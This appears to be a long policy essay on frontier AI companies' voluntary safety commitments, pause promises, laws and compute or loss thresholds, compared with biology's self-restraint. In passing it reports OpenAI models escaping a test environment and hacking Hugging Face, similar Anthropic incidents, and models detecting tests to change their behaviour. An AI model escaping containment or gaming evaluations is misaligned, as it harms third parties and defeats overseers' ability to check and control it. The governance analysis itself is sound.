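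Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) suggests that more companies are working with the government. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The 2023 commitments probably didn't cause this, since the new agreements came almost three years later and xAI had never made those commitments.

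### Who published a safety policy

The Seoul promise to publish a policy is easier to check, because anyone can look for the policy on a company's website. In March 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. If that count is complete, at least four of the 16 original signatories still had no policy more than a year after the deadline. The number could be higher, because some of the 12 policies may belong to companies that signed later or not at all.

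One of the missing companies is Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai. It failed the safety framework category in independent safety grades that Axios reported, because it had published no framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba failed for the same reason, but neither was an original Seoul signatory.

Publishing a policy did not guarantee a good grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored far ahead of the other companies, and the gap was growing. xAI and Meta had policies but made no commitment to monitor safety, and showed no evidence of spending more than a minimal amount on safety research. xAI had published only a draft by the Seoul deadline, and took about six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

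Companies have also been late with reports on particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when it was probably the strongest model on the market, and published a safety report about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, but anyone could use the model before the report came out.

In a newer, narrower rating from August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on their published plans for containing a model that gets out of control. According to the design firm ZURB, OpenAI came first with three points out of five, mostly because it had paused some work and described how. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

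ZURB also reports a lawyer's explanation for the silence. If a company makes a very specific promise and breaks it, customers or regulators may accuse it of deceptive marketing. This legal risk gives companies a reason to keep their voluntary promises vague.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

The most important promise in these policies is to stop if a model is too dangerous. Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote contained an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival about to reach one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

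In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it now commits to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
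- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable only if it could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that matter to international security. The policy requires no delay if several companies are racing and one is careless, which seems the most likely danger. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which it could do without any policy.

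The company argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It admits that "this situation has not yet arisen", but events that winter gave the argument some support. The Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic refused to give way in a dispute over limits on their use, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

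Critics reply that a promise means little if the company drops it when keeping it looks burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust and argues that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund add that many people had taken the old promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

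Williams and Freund were also unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They think that if the promise had stayed in place, Anthropic would have been tempted to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, or to use the exception and play down the extra risk. The new policy at least requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and the policy requires outside review only in certain cases.

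The timing of another change supports the critics. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not reached this level, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped its promise to make such a case. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the newest model, so it was still working on the problem.

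Smaller revisions followed a similar pattern. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, which may well be true, and few companies volunteer such minor lapses. Still, companies that set their own deadlines can extend the ones they miss, so they will rarely be in breach for long.

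Anthropic had planned to protect its more advanced models against theft by governments. In 2026, it changed that plan into a recommendation for the whole industry and kept the security measures it already had.

A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their own promises conditional on what competitors did. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy, its safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

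### Models that companies held back

Companies delayed more work in 2026 than one would expect from the revisions' weaker wording. OpenAI's model Astra is the best candidate for a release that a published policy delayed.

The top danger level in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, is Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model rated Critical and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly soon afterward but to limit its strongest hacking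 abilities to trusted testers at first.

OpenAI named the threshold at the time and gave up some of its lead in a close race. It also gave up computing power to run new monitoring, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead at about 20%.

But OpenAI had reasons to be careful besides the framework. A few weeks earlier, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, and both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The embarrassment might have led OpenAI to slow down even without a framework. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made another scandal potentially more damaging.

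OpenAI began to rewrite the framework that same month, so outsiders will find it harder to judge the company by its original rules. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which applies the framework, in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). At Seoul, OpenAI had promised clear roles and enough resources for applying the framework.

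Anthropic took the opposite position that August, arguing that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. In the report, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to sell. Model 2 therefore shouldn't count as one that Anthropic held back for safety.

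On November 30, Anthropic announced a pause, delaying its next model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, particularly against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The written policy probably did not require the delay. Anthropic was not clearly ahead of every rival, since OpenAI also had very powerful unreleased models, and Anthropic is unlikely to have had strong evidence that every competitor had good safeguards. In February it had removed cyber operations from the policy's list of abilities to watch. The delay is therefore better evidence that the company's leaders were worried than that the policy constrained them. They were also under pressure from many of Anthropic's old allies in AI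 safety, who had begun to criticize the company.

The delay seems to have cost Anthropic less than the argument about competition would suggest. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share price jumped on the news. The delay was only six weeks, though, and investors might react differently to a year.

Some restricted releases in 2026 did not reflect a company's promise. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports complaints from investors and executives that the government was making ad hoc decisions about who could use the newest models. When a company holds back a model because officials want it to, it is not keeping a voluntary commitment.

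### What employees told Axios

A company that delays a model's release can still use the model internally. Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources told her that the models were hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

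OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Companies are rarely reported to have delayed training rather than release. Delaying training matters more because a stolen or misbehaving model can do damage before any customer has access.

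The sources were anonymous and chose to talk, so the report can't show how many employees agree with them. If the sources are right, though, both companies may be close to the situation they described at Seoul, in which no available safeguard is good enough and the company must not develop or deploy the model. Each company decides for itself whether it has reached that point, and outsiders have no agreed way to check.

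In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in the company's old policy, which applied to each dangerous model.

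### Which promises are now law

Williams and Freund write that companies' voluntary policies provided a foundation for laws in Europe, California and New York. Those laws more fully incorporated the promises to assess and disclose risks than the promise to stop.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft |
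| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |

The European law has the strongest penalties. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

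Under California's law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for ignoring its own published framework. This makes a voluntary promise binding, but the company still decides what to promise, and the risk of a fine gives it a reason to set easy targets.

Anthropic has dealt with this by writing a separate document for regulators, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The company says it wants to keep the policy focused on the worst risks. As a result, its more ambitious goals stay outside the document it wrote to comply with the law. It has met some of them anyway. For example, it aimed to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as hundreds of outside testers do. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself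 judged whether it had succeeded.

The United States still has no federal law replacing the White House commitments, which the companies agreed to keep until rules on the same subjects came into force. The commitments remained in place when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, but in practice newer arrangements have superseded them. By August 2026 the White House had written a voluntary framework for vetting models before release. It planned to show the details only to selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so nobody else could check whether a company had followed the framework.

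On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a public accord on what he calls super intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An audit by an independent firm would improve on the 2023 commitments, which came with no check. But the accord is voluntary too, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

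Amodei wants Congress to go further, and his outline for a federal law includes mandatory audits, evaluators inside every frontier company and a limit on how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. A limit on all American developers would remove part of Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause, since its domestic rivals would also have to slow down. The limit would not bind Chinese companies, so Amodei relies on talks with Beijing and restrictions on exports to China to address them.

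## Which lessons carry over to AI commitments and which do not

People can use biology's record to argue for opposite conclusions about AI promises. In October 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown, Fountain (2026) asked on American public radio, in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, whether AI leaders could follow those scientists' example. A pessimist could point to He Jiankui, who made gene-edited babies although most of his field opposed it.

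### Two arguments from biology

The hopeful argument is that biologists held back from dangerous experiments, that nonbinding declarations caused them to hold back, and that AI companies are enough like biologists for nonbinding commitments to work on them too.

Biologists put off the listed gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and a New York laboratory stopped growing embryos at day 14 in 2016. There is fairly good evidence that a text was responsible in both cases, and that the medical journals' rule led researchers to register trials. But the sacrifices were small: a seven-month delay, a lost chance to improve a failing culture, and the time it takes to fill in a form. Following the Nuremberg Code would have required much more of doctors, and the Code had little visible effect on American hospitals until a funder required ethics review.

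The evidence from biology supports the narrow claim that scientists will often keep to a modest, specific limit. At Seoul, AI companies made a much larger promise, to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe enough.

He Jiankui knew what his colleagues thought and went ahead anyway, as pessimists point out, but he broke no promise of his own. Other people wrote the academies' criteria and he never signed them, whereas AI companies signed their commitments and wrote many of them. We also can't infer much from one breach about how many other laboratories the norm deterred.

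The harm a single breach can do is a better reason for pessimism. Suppose five companies each independently have a 10% chance of building something catastrophic, and a promise cuts that to 2%. The chance that at least one of them does it falls from 41% to about 10%. A norm that reduced the risk of embryo editing by that much would count as a success, because a breach harms one family and perhaps its descendants. But a 10% chance of a disaster that reaches millions of people is still far too high. Dangerous models can also spread faster than edited genes, because a thief can copy the weights, and OpenAI's models have already broken into another company's systems. AI promises would therefore have to work considerably better than the promises in biology did.

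### What held biologists back

Whether they can depends on the things that made biologists' restraint work, most of which are weaker or missing in AI:

| What helped in biology | Example | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A limit anyone can check | 14 days for embryos | Training compute, a poor guide to what a model can do |
| A funder who can withhold money | NIH grants | None, since companies pay from sales and investment |
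| A committee that approves work first | Hospital review boards | Company staff, sometimes with invited outsiders |
| A journal whose refusal hurts | Trial registration | None |
| Colleagues able to see the work | Gene splicing in the 1970s | Employees and a few outside evaluators |
| A law in reserve | Bills in Congress in the 1970s | Laws in Europe and some American states |

### Counting operations instead of days

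Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like a number of days, it is easy to write into a rule, and a company can calculate it before training begins. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

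Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute they took.

A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would not have stopped Anthropic from building most of its 2026 models, and a legal duty that applies only to models above that threshold would not have covered them. But California's SB 53 still requires a large company to publish a safety framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold.

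But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation. If they triple efficiency every year, a model that takes 9 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years and fall below the limit without being any less capable. Human embryos, by contrast, are at about the same stage at day 14 in every laboratory, and that will still be true next year.

Biology has one close parallel, the embryo models that scientists build from stem cells. A limit measured in days fails for them in much the same way that a limit measured in training operations fails for an efficiently trained AI model.

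Efficient training also makes it harder to monitor AI development from outside. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in 2023, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days, which is hard to hide. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 3,200 chips over the same period, and far more organizations have that many.

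backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an anonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for proposed treaties that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that it covered most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. That would leave a high limit some value for the very largest models, but only until other developers could match them with less compute.

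A regulator who lowers the limit to catch the most efficient companies will also catch less skilled ones, whose models can do much less with the same compute. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks a federal limit of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. He has a point about small developers, but he also said the limit was about 100 times below the compute of leading models. For most Claude models the gap is less than tenfold, so the limit is closer to leading models than he suggests.

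### Limits on what a model can do

The obvious alternative is to limit a model's ability directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the most specific recent proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). His measure of ability is perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

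*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a hidden sample of OpenAI's code, and that the loss had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behavior better, for example with a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

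A loss limit would catch some of what a compute limit misses, because better pretraining methods lower the loss even when compute stays the same. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. A loss limit still falls well short of a count of days.

Companies can't yet compare their losses because, as Kaplan points out, each measures loss on its own private code. They also split text into fragments, called tokens, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one company splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 87, their losses per token are 0.70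 and about 0.80. Companies could solve both problems by dividing total loss by the number of characters and using the same hidden text, but someone would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

Loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a company trains a model by rewarding good answers. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. A company that had reached the loss limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be the more dangerous path.

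A lab could also reach the limit very quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which is less time than Britain has spent reviewing the 14-day limit.

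A workable limit on models' abilities would therefore need outsiders to run or watch the same tests at every company, on fully trained models. It would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, because those can also escape or be stolen. The consequence of failing would have to be settled beforehand. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi argues for clear triggers of this kind because he thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough.

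A model might look safe on even a good test only because it recognized the test. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect tests and change their behavior. Embryo research doesn't have this problem, because an embryo can't tell that someone is examining it.

### Limiting research compute

Some researchers would limit how much compute a company spends on making its models more capable, rather than the size of each model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on improving capabilities from 64% to about 19%, and uses the rest mostly to serve customers and work on safety.

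Kaplan's disclosure weakens this idea less, because the idea covers all the experiments behind a model as well as the final training run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, halving research compute with the same researchers would slow progress by about 27%, which is useful but much less than a halt. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough, and would use it to prepare stronger rules.

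The hard part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that slows progress when companies obey it, that companies can't escape by relabeling their work, and that experts can apply without much disagreement. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities research. The 14-day limit did well on all three counts until embryo models gave scientists a way around it. A definition of capabilities research will probably do worse, because a company can describe much of its capabilities work as safety research or product development.

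### Money, permission and publication

The NIH could make American scientists follow its gene-splicing guidelines and set up review boards because it paid for so much of their work. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, and they earn more by going ahead than by holding back. The government is one of those customers, but in one case it punished restraint. The Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after the company insisted on keeping limits on how they could be used.

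Nobody has to approve most AI models before a company trains them. But AI can be subject to prior approval, as it already is in medicine. By early 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, according to Rost, who rates the agency's accountability as strong because it reviews evidence beforehand and can recall a product afterward. However, most of those devices do one narrow task, so reviewers can still assess them, and the agency had not authorized any generative AI device.

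AI also has no equivalent of the journals' rule on trial registration, which worked because researchers needed to publish in those journals. An AI company can release a model and profit from it without publishing anything about it.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, point out a related difference between AI and vaccines. A vaccine developer has to show regulators that it followed the safety procedures before it can earn anything. In most cases, the winner of an AI race can deploy its product and profit without doing so.

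### Work that outsiders can't see

Gene splicers in the 1970s talked about their experiments at conferences and had to publish to get credit. AI companies keep most of their research secret, partly to protect it from rivals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the public can't see what goes on inside AI companies. The company has begun publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. It also plans to give evaluators from several organizations access to its internal work.

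In an early test of such access, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the group could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. That concern is legitimate, and METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Still, readers have to trust METR about the redacted evidence, whereas readers of the 2016 embryo papers did not have to trust an inspector.

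Rost argues that secrecy of this kind is only part of the problem. He compares six arrangements for governing AI, from software that advises judges on sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier companies. He asks six questions about each, including whether the people affected can understand the reasons for decisions, whether they can challenge them, and whether anyone can halt the system. The sentencing software's method is a trade secret, so forcing the vendor to disclose it would restore much of the oversight. For frontier models, he thinks even full access to the weights and training records would not be enough, because the models can detect when they are being tested.

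He calls the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six. They also govern the most capable systems, so he can't tell whether the governance is weak because the models are hard to understand or because the companies wrote weak rules. Better rules would fix only the second problem. He made all 36 ratings himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test. The biological cases suggest that rule design explains much of the weakness. Embryos are no harder to understand in a private clinic than in a university, but clinics have had much weaker oversight.

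### What favors AI

Commitments are in some ways easier to reach and check in AI than in biology. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, whereas CRISPR is cheap enough for a great many laboratories to use, and it is much easier to get a few chief executives to agree than thousands of biologists. The companies' data centers are large and use enormous amounts of electricity, so inspectors would know where to go, even if they couldn't tell from outside what the computers were doing.

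Public promises also give courts and regulators something to enforce. No one could have sued He Jiankui for ignoring the academies' criteria, because he had never agreed to them. California can already enforce AI companies' own safety frameworks, but the companies can respond by promising less. This advantage therefore depends on the law setting a minimum.

In the 1970s, the mere threat of legislation helped restrain gene-splicing researchers. AI companies already face laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach in SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. The paper describes SB 53 as a first step, mainly a way to gather evidence for later laws.

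The threat of stricter law is weaker if politicians believe that regulation would let China win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, answers that AI leads don't last long enough to be worth the risk. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a company could worry about so small a gap, because it might lose its lead after even a short pause. Abiri's argument is better suited to persuading governments, which can weigh the risks to everyone, than companies whose income depends on staying ahead.

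### A model of pledges and punishment

With few rivals, companies can agree more easily, but each also watches the others closely and may gain a lot by cheating. Han and colleagues built a mathematical model of this situation.

Two companies race through about 100 rounds of development for a prize worth 10,000. In each round, a company can work safely, which costs 1, or unsafely, which costs nothing and makes the company 1.5 times as fast. They also share a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The faster company wins the prize, and they split it if they tie. An unsafe company risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

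If the chance of disaster is 60%, a company can expect to earn about this much per round:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Company works safely** | 51 | 1 |
| **Company works unsafely** | 61 | 31 |

Each company earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does, so both do it and earn 31 each. If both had worked safely, they would have earned 51 each. With these numbers, this conflict exists when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, companies choose safety without any help. Below it, both earn more by taking the risk.

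Han and colleagues then let the companies make a pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. If one breaks it, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. A company that refuses to pledge faces no punishment for working unsafely.

In much of the conflict range, the most successful companies pledge, keep their word and punish cheats. They work safely only when their rival has pledged too, so a rival that refuses can't exploit them. When the risk is low, companies that openly refuse to pledge do best. Punishing all unsafe work would discourage these companies, which Han and colleagues count as over-regulation.

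Pledges work less well if punishing a cheat slows the punisher a lot. In the main example, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If the punisher slows only from 1 to 0.7, it stays ahead. If it loses as much speed as the cheat does, it stops completely, and some cheats survive.

The model supports promises with penalties, but several of its assumptions don't fit today's AI companies:

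- Companies in the model know when a rival has cheated. Real ones often can't see what a rival is training.
- Somebody can slow the cheat enough to lose it the race. California's fines would barely slow a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.
- A disaster hurts only the company that took the risk. That is why the model treats unsafe racing as desirable even at a 30% chance of disaster. If the public also suffers, safety becomes the better choice at much lower risks.
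- Companies can't rewrite a pledge after making it. Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause.

Anthropic's current policy resembles the successful strategy in one respect, since part of it depends on whether competitors have good safeguards. But it includes no penalty for competitors that lack them.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers have deliberately borrowed from Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, held a meeting at the same conference center. The meeting produced 23 principles, including one urging developers to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited human cloning and germline modification as examples of technologies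 that society had already paused. No leading company announced that it would pause training.

Like the 1974 letter, the 2023 letter on AI gave a short list of forbidden work and a time limit. The main difference was that Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to lose by stopping, signed the 1974 letter, while the leaders of the top AI companies did not promise to pause along with the signers of the 2023 letter. In this respect, the 2023 letter was closer to the 2015 appeal in *Nature*, which asked other people to stop.

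One complaint about Asilomar is that the organizers chose a narrow question and decided who would answer it. The complaint applies equally to the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. This arrangement could be defended on the grounds that the companies have most of the expertise, as the biologists did in 1975, but responsibility for the biologists' guidelines soon passed to the NIH, which did not need to sell gene-spliced products.

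Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, compares the AI executives' warnings with the alarm over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. That may be a closer parallel than Asilomar, because the flu researchers who paused in 2012 already had their main results, and some AI companies that talk about slowing down already use very powerful models internally.

The comparison with Asilomar has been somewhat stronger since September 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models that month "at a real competitive cost". If so, a leading company gave something up, as Boyer and Cohen did. But the Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier. The 1974 pause had no outside verifier either, but a biologist who broke it would have had to publish to benefit, and an AI company doesn't.

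### Practical lessons

The 14-day limit was probably easier to accept because no laboratory could reach it at the time. AI companies should likewise decide what they will do at a dangerous level of ability before any of them is close to it. Anthropic chose the wrong time when it replaced one of its thresholds two weeks after announcing that it could barely rule out having reached it.

The embryo limit has two triggers, a number of days and the appearance of the primitive streak. An AI rule could also combine a number with a sign of danger, requiring outside tests at a fixed amount of compute or when a model trained with less compute shows a listed ability. The compute threshold would catch large projects before they finish, and the ability test would catch efficient ones.

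**AI companies should register large training runs before they start.** An earlier registry entry might have exposed He Jiankui's experiment before the births. Companies could tell a regulator in confidence about each large run, its purpose and its planned safety tests. As with clinical trials, they would also need a reason to register, such as a ban on selling unregistered models.

An outside body should have something to withhold if a company breaks its AI commitments. Review boards became common in American research once the Public Health Service made its grants depend on them. Governments could likewise make their AI contracts depend on companies keeping their commitments. A contract is worth less to a frontier company than grants were to a university, so withholding permission to sell would probably be a stronger incentive.

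**People should know where to report.** Some of the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plan later said they hadn't known whom to tell. Employees of AI companies seem more willing to talk, judging by those who spoke to Axios. They should be able to report to an official who can inspect the company and protect them from retaliation.

Most sponsors missed the American deadline for posting trial results, and the FDA apparently fined none of them. AI regulators will eventually have to use their existing penalties against a large company if they want the others to take the rules seriously. Until then, they could at least publish who has complied, as researchers did for European trials.

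The stem cell society relaxed its own 14-day limit, while Parliament has kept Britain's. AI companies will learn things about their models that justify changing a threshold, and they should be able to propose the change. But a public body should make the decision, after hearing from people who won't profit from the change.
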